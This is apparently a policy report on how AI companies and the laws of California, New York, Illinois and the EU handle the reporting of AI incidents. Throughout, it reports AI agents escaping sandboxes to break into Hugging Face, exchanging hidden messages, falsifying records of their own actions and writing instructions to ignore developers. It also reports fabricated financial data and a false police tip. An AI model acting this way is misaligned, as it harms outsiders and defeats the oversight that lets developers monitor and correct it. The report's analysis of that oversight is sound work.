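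The rules have two weaknesses. The deadlines depend on the track, but there is no stated limit on how long the teams may take to choose one. The slowest track is also generally for complex cases involving third parties, which would probably include the Hugging Face break-in and the wiki. Outsiders in those cases most need a prompt warning, because they may have passwords to change or pages to delete. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, but it doesn't have to, and legal or security obligations can delay the details.

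The six reports OpenAI released with the framework show how low its threshold for disclosure can be. In one case, an unreleased model added instructions to its own working summaries, including directions to ignore messages from developers. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model searched public code for exposed access keys, failed to get the earnings data it needed, and made up the figures. Most software companies would have treated the second case as a bug or missed it entirely.

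The six reports also hint at how long detection takes. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes them as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October. Both can be true if OpenAI discovered the October incident only later, in which case at least four and a half months passed before the first signal. Publication came 320 to 350 days after onset.

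OpenAI's framework is voluntary. The company can change the framework's tracks at any time, and it decides which track a case belongs in. Johnston told Fortune (2026) that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that expanding the law would be a more durable solution. Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, said the company hoped its rules would help inform shared standards and regulation.

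### Anthropic's responsible scaling officer

Anthropic gives one named role more authority than the other companies do. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025, since revised) makes a responsible scaling officer accountable for carrying out the policy. The officer and the chief executive decide whether a model's abilities and safeguards allow the company to train or release it.

Staff can also report possible breaches of the policy to the officer anonymously, so they can bypass a manager who doesn't want to hear about a problem. Anthropic promises to investigate these reports and protect the staff who make them from retaliation. The officer tells the board about serious breaches, and complaints about the officer can go directly to board members.

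But a noncompliance report is about whether Anthropic broke its own policy, not whether a model did harm. Suppose an employee had noticed in April 2026 that a hacking test was connected to the internet. However dangerous the connection was, the employee could have reported it as noncompliance only if the policy required a sealed test. The process also has no published deadline, so it is better suited to investigating a cover-up than to stopping an agent that is attacking somebody.

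Anthropic's commitment to notify the US government has a similar limit. The company promised to tell "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed safeguards above the second level of its safety scale. That need depends on what the model can do, so an attack by a less capable model would not trigger the commitment.

Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip. This did not break any published time limit, because the company had none.

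### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The other three companies had published even less about incidents by November 2025. Google DeepMind's policy says the company aims to share information with authorities, but doesn't promise to, and the aim applies only if a model has reached one of the company's critical capability levels and poses an "unmitigated and material risk" to public safety. The survey found no commitment by Meta or xAI to notify governments. xAI had written that it aimed to be publicly transparent about managing risks, but had not said whether it would publish reports on misuse or misaligned models.

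Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information about flaws, threats and worrying new abilities. This might help one developer warn another about a dangerous model, but telling a competitor does not inform the person harmed. The agreement covers only national security and public safety, and the Future of Life Institute found few details of how the companies use it.

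Z.ai, a Chinese developer, said in the same survey that it had a written emergency plan with a threshold for activating it, a named incident commander and a round-the-clock duty rota. It also said it could restore an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours and had run at least one live drill in the past year. These claims are self-reported, but they do show that an AI company can adopt the arrangements PagerDuty and Google use for outages, and can disclose them without revealing much that would help an attacker.

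### The Tumbler Ridge account

A company's own threshold can also determine whether the police hear about a dangerous user. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI had banned the killer's ChatGPT account the previous June, after automated tools and human reviewers identified it as promoting violence, but had not told the police.

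OpenAI's threshold for referring an account to police at the time was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. The company considered referring the account to the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but concluded that the conversations did not show credible or imminent planning. About a dozen employees had discussed the case, according to the Wall Street Journal, which revealed the decision ten days after the shooting. Some wanted to alert the police, but OpenAI's leaders decided against it. The company contacted the police after the attack, about eight months after it banned the account.

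OpenAI had reasons for setting a high threshold for reporting users to the police. Many people write about violence in fiction, in anger or in distress, and a police visit can frighten or endanger someone who was never going to hurt anyone. Some users will also stop asking for help if they expect a company to report them. OpenAI defended its approach by citing the privacy and distress of young people and their families.

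But the threshold required evidence that a chat transcript may not contain. A person planning an attack doesn't need to tell a chatbot the date or the target, and an attack that is months away is not imminent. Banning the account enforced OpenAI's rules but did not reduce the possible danger to other people. The ban also didn't keep the user off ChatGPT. OpenAI later found that the user had a second account.

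In late February 2026, under pressure from the Canadian government, OpenAI loosened its referral criteria. It no longer requires a user to have discussed a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help assess difficult cases. OpenAI also set up a direct contact with the Canadian police. It said it would have referred the June 2025 account under the new criteria.

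A referral might not have prevented the shooting, and under the new criteria the police will probably receive more reports about people who pose no threat. Nobody outside OpenAI could weigh those tradeoffs in 2025, because the company chose the threshold, applied it and did not disclose the result. The employees who disagreed could not take their objection any further inside the company. The right of appeal that OpenAI introduced in September 2026 covers misbehaving models but not dangerous users, and appeals go to senior leadership, which had already made the decision in this case.

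## Reporting laws in the United States and Europe

Laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union set disclosure deadlines that OpenAI cannot change, unlike the ones it sets itself. In each of these places, the company still makes the first decision about whether it has to report an event, so what gets reported depends heavily on how the law defines an incident.

### California's SB 53

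California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The model does not have to be on sale.

These companies must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, lists four kinds:

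- somebody gains access to a model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine its output) without permission, or alters or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only if it happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

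A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

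Gomez and colleagues point out that deception is the only one of the four that a company may have to report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign state copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to tell California until somebody was hurt. The law's whistleblower protections use a separate definition that also covers property damage from stolen weights, but the reporting duty does not cover such damage.

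The company has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it, but the law does not define discovery. A regulator could argue that a company discovers an incident when an employee first sees the evidence, and the company could reply that discovery happens only when its lawyers conclude that the event meets the legal definition of an incident.

If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has only 24 hours from discovering the danger to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. But the rule covers only events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, which usually means that somebody has already been hurt. Suppose criminals copy a model's weights and the developer learns that they plan to use the model against a hospital the next day. On a literal reading, the theft is not yet a critical safety incident, so the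 24-hour deadline doesn't apply.

The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The state cannot tell from a single date how long the company took to notice the event or to classify it as an incident. The company may amend its report later but does not have to.

Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers and may review those from the public.

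The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Legislators justified the exemption by arguing that a published report could endanger the public or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to keep an unfixed flaw secret for a while, but the exemption has no end date.

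Cal OES has to produce an anonymised summary of the reports every year instead of releasing the reports themselves. The first summary is due on 1 January 2027, and California's official tracking page, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows none filed so far. Outsiders therefore don't know whether any company has reported a critical safety incident.

A large developer, defined as one with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty doesn't apply to them. The maximum for one violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue.

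The chance of getting caught probably matters more than the size of the penalty. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group ARI, objects that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### The Hugging Face breach under California law

The July break-in at Hugging Face was the first major test of the definition:

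| Kind of incident | What happened | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or altered weights | The agents took credentials and private code from Hugging Face. Nobody reported an injury or the theft of a frontier model's weights. | No |
| Catastrophic harm | The agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight, but the damage was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion. | No |
| Loss of control | OpenAI's agents left their sandboxes and attacked another company, but nobody was hurt. | No |
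| Deception | The agents exchanged secret messages and falsified some records of their actions. | Disputed |

Arnold and Llerena (2026) examined the deception clause a few days after OpenAI's announcement, in an analysis for the Institute for Law and AI titled *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They were unsure whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. The agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task, and no public information at the time showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

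Arnold and Llerena thought the exclusion for evaluations arguably did not apply. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they knew, had not set out to elicit deception or an attack on a real company. They thought the hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, because the break-in had injured nobody and cost relatively little. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

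*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, by the San Francisco broadcaster KQED, reaches the same conclusion for a different reason. It reads the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour in question, and nobody had asked OpenAI's agents to leave their isolated system. The exclusion would better fit another case in the article, in which an early Mythos model from Anthropic escaped from its isolated system after a researcher dared it to.

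Evidence that came out in August strengthens the case for a report. The agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, during training rather than an evaluation. METR and Redwood Research also found that agents had falsified some records of their own actions. OpenAI could reply that the falsifications were small and left its monitors' logs intact, so the agents had not subverted its monitoring.

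OpenAI probably did not have to report the break-in, but the case that it did is stronger than it looked in July. The weakest part of that case is still the claim that the break-in posed a catastrophic risk. However, the law lists an unsupervised cyberattack as one route to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out.

At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, said that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI and METR published most of the evidence about the agents' deception 16 days later, but Cal OES did not publicly change its view. A spokesperson told Mission Local for a September article that the law was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

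Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since announced an investigation into the hack.

If the agents' behaviour did count as deception, the deadline would depend on the date of discovery:

| Possible date of discovery | Report due |
|---|---|
| 26 May: an internal team sees agents using the internet without permission | 10 June |
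| 27 June: on-call staff trace an alert to the agents | 12 July |
| 5 July: OpenAI opens a security incident | 20 July |
| 20 July: OpenAI links its agents to Hugging Face | 4 August |

The earliest and latest deadlines are 55 days apart. Under the earliest, California would have received a report a month before the break-in. OpenAI would have a strong argument for the latest, because the staff who saw the first signs had not recognised that those signs needed a response. A company that is slow to declare an incident can therefore claim a later deadline.

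Arnold and Llerena object more broadly to the deception clause because a company often cannot tell whether a model deceived it, or whether an event points to greater danger, until somebody has investigated. Reports are meant to give the government that information, but under SB 53 a company needs the information to know whether it must report.

### Attempts to strengthen the law

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53, a law it began supporting only after Governor Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes OpenAI's proposed definition of these incidents, which covers conduct that "could bypass a third party’s security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger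 cybersecurity requirements throughout a model's development.

The proposed definition would cover the attack on Hugging Face, and the word "could" would extend it to some failed attempts. But it requires both a security bypass and a threat to confidential information. The agents that filled a German wiki with messages met neither requirement, because anyone could edit the wiki and its pages were public. The false tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not count either.

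SB 53's definition of a frontier model already includes models still in training, although OpenAI presented the change as extending the law to them. The reporting form also includes a question about internal use. OpenAI did not have to report mainly because the law's threshold for harm is so high. OpenAI's proposal would matter because it would add a duty to monitor and remove the requirement that somebody be hurt.

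Critics questioned OpenAI's motives. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the new rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would struggle to pay for the extra staff and monitoring (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). OpenAI itself had warned Newsom a year earlier that young companies often could not absorb such costs. Kimura added that the safeguards might still be necessary.

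How strong this objection is depends on whom the new duties would cover. If they applied only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, as SB 53's penalties do, most start-ups would be exempt. If they instead depended on computing power, a younger company training a model similar in size to those developers' models might be covered.

Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure of such attacks 18 days before OpenAI did. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigned for SB 53, found OpenAI's account of its past support "a little funny". But he welcomed the request, because many policymakers still don't realise that a model can be dangerous before its release.

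The legislative session was almost over, and California has not yet changed the definition. The changes proposed since then have come from the governor and from legislators:

- On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to draft new safety rules. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, notes that the order revived the idea of a "kill switch", part of a bill that he had vetoed in 2024.
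- On 27 October, legislators held a hearing on SB 53 and promised a "comprehensive" package of bills in the next session, as Leathley (2026), in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*, reports.
- On 18 November, Newsom's administration recommended expanding incident reporting and giving the state power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).
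- On 1 December, Newsom said that four legislators had drafted bills based on those recommendations and that he would issue an executive order the following week to help agencies prepare for them.

Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide what happens to the bills. Wolffe (2026) reports in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* that Becerra has promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. That could mean anything from a lower threshold to longer reports. An executive order can prepare agencies for a new definition but cannot change the one in SB 53.

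Legislators have a reason not to rush into stricter AI rules, since acting too early could entrench bad policies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report on putting SB 53 into practice from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before legislators commit themselves to such rules. The report also concludes that California needs to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. SB 53 is a poor way to gather evidence if it does not cover the best-documented incident of its first year.

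### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California does, according to Arnold and Llerena. Applying either to the Hugging Face breach would raise the same questions about deception and catastrophic risk.

New York's deadline is 72 hours, compared with California's 15 days. If both laws had been in force and the breach had qualified, New York's deadline would have fallen on 23 July and California's on 4 August, counting from the day OpenAI made the link. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year after California's, and sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

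A shorter deadline does not affect events outside the definition. It could even discourage a company from deciding quickly that an event qualifies, if the company believes the 72 hours start with that decision.

The states also differ in what officials may do with the information they receive. Arnold and Llerena criticise laws that restrict states from sharing companies' assessments of the risks from internal use, and give the example of information "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". Those assessments may describe worrying behaviour that never becomes a reportable incident, and the federal government is usually better placed than a state to act on national security threats.

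*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends their general approach. It argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument against telling companies exactly how to build a sandbox, but a weaker defence of the reporting threshold, because a law based on transparency depends on companies reporting the events that would show whether their safeguards work.

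Under California's SB 53, Cal OES may designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state law. Developers can then comply with that rule instead, even if it does not require a report to California. The reporting requirement that the White House introduced after Anthropic's October disclosures could qualify only if it were at least as strict.

### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

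The EU's AI Act has one reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and another for the most powerful general-purpose models. Both concern a "serious incident", which is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
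- serious harm to property or the environment.

This threshold is far lower than California's, since one death or serious injury is enough. The word "indirectly" also covers cases in which a person acts on a system's bad output. But the definition still generally requires harm. Gomez and colleagues treat the clause on fundamental rights as a partial exception. They doubt that companies can apply it, because a company would have to list every relevant obligation, work out what would breach each one, and identify signs of a breach that it could detect in its own data.

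Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run critical infrastructure. The provider must report an incident to the authority in the country where it occurred as soon as the provider establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The final deadline is usually 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (broadly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several countries). A provider that does not yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report first.

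Article 73 also protects evidence. Until a provider has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later study of the causes. OpenAI lost evidence in July, when its staff rebuilt the package store and erased the agents' first message board as a side effect. The rule would not have applied, because the package store was not a high-risk AI system, but an investigator would have wanted the same protection.

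The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, so it will have little practical effect before those dates.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

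Article 55 of the AI Act, which is already in force, requires companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" to report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies, and to national authorities where appropriate. The article doesn't set a number of days. Companies can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only its chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, but Article 55 still applies to it.

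Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm:

| What the serious incident involves | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
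| A death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code counts the deadline for the first report from the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved. Until the incident is resolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks. A final report is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved.

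The reports contain much more than California's. A company has to give, as far as it knows them, the start and end dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model involved, what the company did in response and a root cause analysis. It also has to include related patterns from its monitoring, such as data on near misses. An authority could use such a report to ask why a company had missed earlier signs, which would be difficult with a one-paragraph description and a single date.

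The Hugging Face breach is much more likely to require a report under these rules than under SB 53, but this is not certain. The Code's five-day deadline for cyberattacks applies only to serious incidents. The best argument that the breach was one is that it harmed property, since the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and took private repositories. Whether that harm was "serious" is open to dispute. The OECD's software classed the breach as a disruption of critical infrastructure, which would mean a two-day deadline, but EU law also requires the disruption to be irreversible, and this one does not appear to have been.

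OpenAI could also argue that the AI Act largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. That defence would work better for the research model that led the attack than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling.

If the breach qualified as a cyberattack, OpenAI's first report was due on 25 July, five days after it made the link. The nine days between the start of the break-in and that discovery would not count toward the deadline. If the incident was still unresolved, the first four-weekly update would have been due by 22 August. The final report would have been due between 17 and 27 September, depending on which of the possible containment dates in July counted as the resolution. OpenAI was still finding other victims of its agents in late September, so it might have argued that the incident was not over.

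Anthropic identified its first three break-ins on 24 July. If they qualified, its first report was due on 29 July, a day before it told the public. Either company could have met its deadline with a confidential report, so the publication dates do not show whether either did.

The other 2026 cases are weaker. A spam filter stopped the false police tip before it could harm anyone. The messages on the German wiki were a nuisance to its moderators but would be hard to call serious harm to property. Yet the wiki case is the only one of these cases publicly known to have been reported to the European Commission. It is unclear whether OpenAI filed that report as a serious incident or volunteered the information.

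The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026, after the first break-ins came to light. Arnold and Llerena expect its reports to be useful to American officials too, because Article 78 of the AI Act allows the Commission and EU countries to share confidential information with non-EU governments that have signed a suitable agreement. A US agency might then learn from the EU about an incident at a Californian company.

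### Testing escalation rules on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues' 2026 study tested whether rules like these catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They started with 27 possible criteria from AI laws, incident databases and other fields, including public health, banking and nuclear safety. They kept those that would help with a decision, had a precedent elsewhere and could work with the information usually available. The result was eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

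| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| 1. Causation | Did AI help cause the incident? |
| 2. Scope | Does an existing legal exemption, such as one for military use, apply? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model assist with a weapon of mass destruction, did somebody take its weights, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Does the incident share a cause with other recent ones, so that they should be assessed together? |
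| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to work together? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems share? |

An assessor can escalate the incident for an international response, issue an alert so that others can prepare, or discard it. Discarding an incident means only that it needs no international response, so a serious crime in one country may still be discarded.

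The researchers then applied the criteria to ten cases, some real and some alleged, and asked what evidence would have been available at different times. They also changed details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change.

| Incident | Outcome | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Immediate escalation |
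| Grok users made sexualised images of real people | Escalate | Severe once assessed together |
| Chatbots contributed to psychological harm | Escalate | Severe once assessed together |
| Russian military intelligence ran influence campaigns with AI | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
| A Russian network planted propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | Shared pattern, spread and irreversibility |
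| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Near miss |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert | A warning sign without severe harm |
| Alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed role for AI |
| An army used AI to choose targets | Discard | Military exemption |
| OpenAI did not warn police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI did not cause the attack |

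Five cases led to escalation, two to an alert and three to nothing. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to AI. The three cases that led to nothing failed for different reasons. The assessment of the ricin case stopped at causation because the accused already knew about toxicology and nobody had confirmed that AI had helped. The military case stopped at scope because governments had exempted such uses, regardless of how many people died.

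In the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, which killed eight people, ChatGPT was a possible source of warning and not a cause of the attack, so the framework had no criterion for it. Reporting laws have much the same gap. They cover harm that a model caused, but not a company's failure to pass on what it knows about a dangerous person.

An early reporting trigger can capture cases such as Moltbook, where security researchers got into the database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The harm was level 2 or 3, but the researchers judged that it could have reached level 4 or 5 if criminals had got in first. SB 53 would not have required a report because nobody was hurt and no model had deceived its developer.

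Gomez and colleagues blame four features of existing rules for missed incidents. Two of these are that the rules require confirmed harm, which the developer often cannot see, and that assessors look at incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok was producing about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, but an assessor might rate any one of them at level 2 or 3. SB 53 refers to damage from "a single incident" and has no provision for adding cases together. EU banking rules, by contrast, require firms to combine related computer failures that share a root cause.

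Companies also cannot apply some of the thresholds in practice. The EU's clause on fundamental rights is too vague, while California's figures are clear but very high. A breach that caused documented psychological harm to 10,000 people could fall below both of California's thresholds, 50 casualties and $1 billion. The EU's rules for financial firms use more modest measures, such as a failure that affects more than 100,000 clients, lasts over 24 hours or costs more than €100,000. Finally, the laws are written as if every incident has a beginning and an end, which does not suit continuing harm across a large population.

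The study can identify gaps, but ten chosen cases cannot show what share of incidents a law would miss. The researchers also tested a framework they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might reach different outcomes. The espionage case shows how much room there is for judgement. It went straight to immediate escalation, although none of the three triggers listed under that criterion obviously describes spies using a coding agent.

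The study examined the law as of April 2026, before the break-in at Hugging Face. Its criterion for immediate escalation would probably have covered the break-in, because it includes a developer's loss of control even if nobody is hurt. But someone would first have had to identify whose model was responsible, and nobody did until 20 July.

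## What delays a declaration

Most reporting deadlines start when a company recognises an incident, so a company that takes weeks to recognise one can still meet those deadlines. Some delays are deliberate, as when Uber's security chief hid a breach, but people who act honestly and read the evidence sensibly can also delay a declaration.

### When declaring is worth the cost

Somebody who is unsure whether an event is serious can compare the harm that a declaration might avoid with the cost of declaring. It is worth declaring an incident if:

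p × H > C

Here *p* is the probability that the event is serious, *H* is the harm that declaring now would avoid if the event is serious, and *C* is the loss from declaring, including any pause in work.

Suppose a monitor flags odd network traffic from a test of an AI agent. The engineer on duty thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent is attacking another company. If it is, pausing the test would avoid $20 million of harm. Pausing would cost $500,000. The expected harm avoided is 5% of $20 million, or $1 million, which is twice the cost, so the engineer should declare an incident. The same is true at any probability above 2.5%.

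But most of the harm would fall on the other company. If the engineer counts only the tenth that would fall on their own employer, the expected harm avoided drops to $100,000 and the pause no longer looks worthwhile. The engineer would wait until the probability passed 25%. If each new clue doubled the odds that the attack was real, reaching 25% would take three more clues. At one clue a week, the declaration would come three weeks late, although nobody had lied or ignored evidence.

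Other changes to the numbers have the same effect:

| Situation | Expected harm avoided, as the decider counts it | Cost of declaring | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The decider counts all the harm | 5% × $20 million = $1 million | $500,000 | Declare |
| The decider counts a tenth of the harm | 5% × $2 million = $100,000 | $500,000 | Wait |
| The decider finds an innocent explanation and lowers the probability to 1% | 1% × $20 million = $200,000 | $500,000 | Wait |
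| A rival would gain from the pause, which triples its cost | 5% × $20 million = $1 million | $1.5 million | Wait |

An honest mistake can delay a declaration. OpenAI staff may have made one on 27 June 2026, when they traced an alert to a hacking test and advised that the test did not need to stop. They could have made that mistake even if they cared about outsiders as much as about OpenAI.

OpenAI's account of that day mentions only whether to stop the test. Declaring an incident without stopping anything would have been much cheaper. If declaring takes $2,000 worth of a few people's time, it is justified under the rule at any probability above 0.01%. A company that treats declaring and pausing as one decision makes its staff wait to declare until they have the stronger evidence that a pause requires.

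Following the rule also means pausing mostly for false alarms, about 19 out of every 20 events like the engineer's. Pausing for all 20 would cost $10 million and avoid about $20 million of harm. The company's accounts would show the $10 million but not the avoided harm, so a manager could easily conclude that the engineer was too nervous.

### Harm to outsiders

In the Hugging Face case, a pause would have delayed OpenAI's research, while the attack damaged another organization's servers. The agents had been using outsiders' credentials since May. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 13 May an agent looked for a missing file using a Hugging Face access token that was already exposed online. On 26 May, other agents found six such tokens, created a repository on Hugging Face and set up a program there to relay web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected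 to the July break-in.

OpenAI has not reported that any of this interrupted its own work. It opened an incident only after the agents crashed its package store in July. Better monitoring of outages may explain the difference in response, but companies also have more reason to monitor failures that cost them money. In August, OpenAI still wrote that the affair had "no impact on OpenAI’s customer data, product functionality, or availability".

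A company can face lawsuits and lose trust for harming outsiders, but only if somebody traces the harm to it. Suppose its agent causes $20 million of harm, and the company would have to pay for all of it if anyone identified the agent. If the chance of that is one in ten, the company's expected cost is $2 million, again a tenth of the harm. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing whose model was responsible, and neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed Claude's break-ins.

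A company can be slow to confirm an incident even when it harms the company's own paying customers. Anthropic took weeks to confirm the faults in Claude in 2025 and in Claude Code in 2026 because the complaints looked like normal variation.

### Release dates and competition

Declaring an incident is harder near a launch, because a pause would certainly delay the release, while the harm it would prevent is only possible. In April 2025, OpenAI's testers felt that the new version of ChatGPT was slightly off, but its managers had a finished product and good results from users. To hold it back, they would have had to give up those measurable gains over a harm they couldn't measure.

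A company that pauses alone may also lose customers to a rival that carries on, so a pause may not be worthwhile for any one company, even if it would be for the whole industry.

There is less evidence that competition delayed the declarations of 2026. The research model that led the attack on Hugging Face was a prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a launch date cannot explain why testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI also halted its largest planned training run in August, which shows that it could accept a major setback, but by then the break-in was public and state prosecutors were asking questions.

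One company's silence can also delay another's first signal. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had published, so it might have searched sooner if OpenAI had announced sooner. Companies could warn each other privately, but experts at The Future Society's session thought worries about antitrust law made companies less willing to do so.

### Liability, reputation and withheld bad news

The same experts listed reputational damage, legal liability and regulatory scrutiny as reasons for organisations to keep AI incidents quiet. They thought harsh penalties would discourage disclosure, and that compulsory reporting could produce poor reports written only to comply. These were opinions from a closed discussion, but economists have measured how companies handle other kinds of bad news.

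*Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) compared how share prices reacted to good and bad announcements. If managers release good news at once but save up bad news until it passes some threshold, bad announcements should move prices more. The paper found this pattern and concluded that managers, on average, delay bad news. The evidence is indirect, since prices may react more strongly to bad news for other reasons. *Do Managers Disclose or Withhold Bad News?* (Bao, Kim and colleagues, 2018) notes that earlier studies conflict on whether managers generally tend to withhold bad news.

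Cyberattacks allow a more direct test, because it often emerges later when a company first learned of an attack. Eli Amir, Shai Levi and Tsafrir Livne studied attacks on publicly traded companies between 2010 and 2015, and summarised the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (2018). They compared attacks that companies had disclosed themselves with attacks that companies had hidden until outsiders found them:

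| Average fall in share value | Company disclosed the attack | Company hid the attack and outsiders found it |
|---|---|---|
| Over three days | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| Over a month | 0.72% | 3.56% |

For a company worth $10 billion, the monthly fall in market value would be $72 million for a disclosed attack and $356 million for a hidden one. This gap suggests that companies hide their more serious attacks. Investors may also have been punishing the concealment, which would exaggerate the gap. But the same pattern appeared in two measures that don't depend on share prices: the companies' own damage estimates, and an index based on the type of data, the number of stolen records and the source of the breach.

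One estimate based on the price gap is that managers disclose an attack once there is about a 40% chance that investors already believe it has happened. The estimate is rough because it depends on assumptions about how managers think. Public companies disclosed about 300 attacks in the period, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 breaches in the US private sector. The difference is weak evidence of concealment, because many of those breaches were probably minor or at companies without public shareholders.

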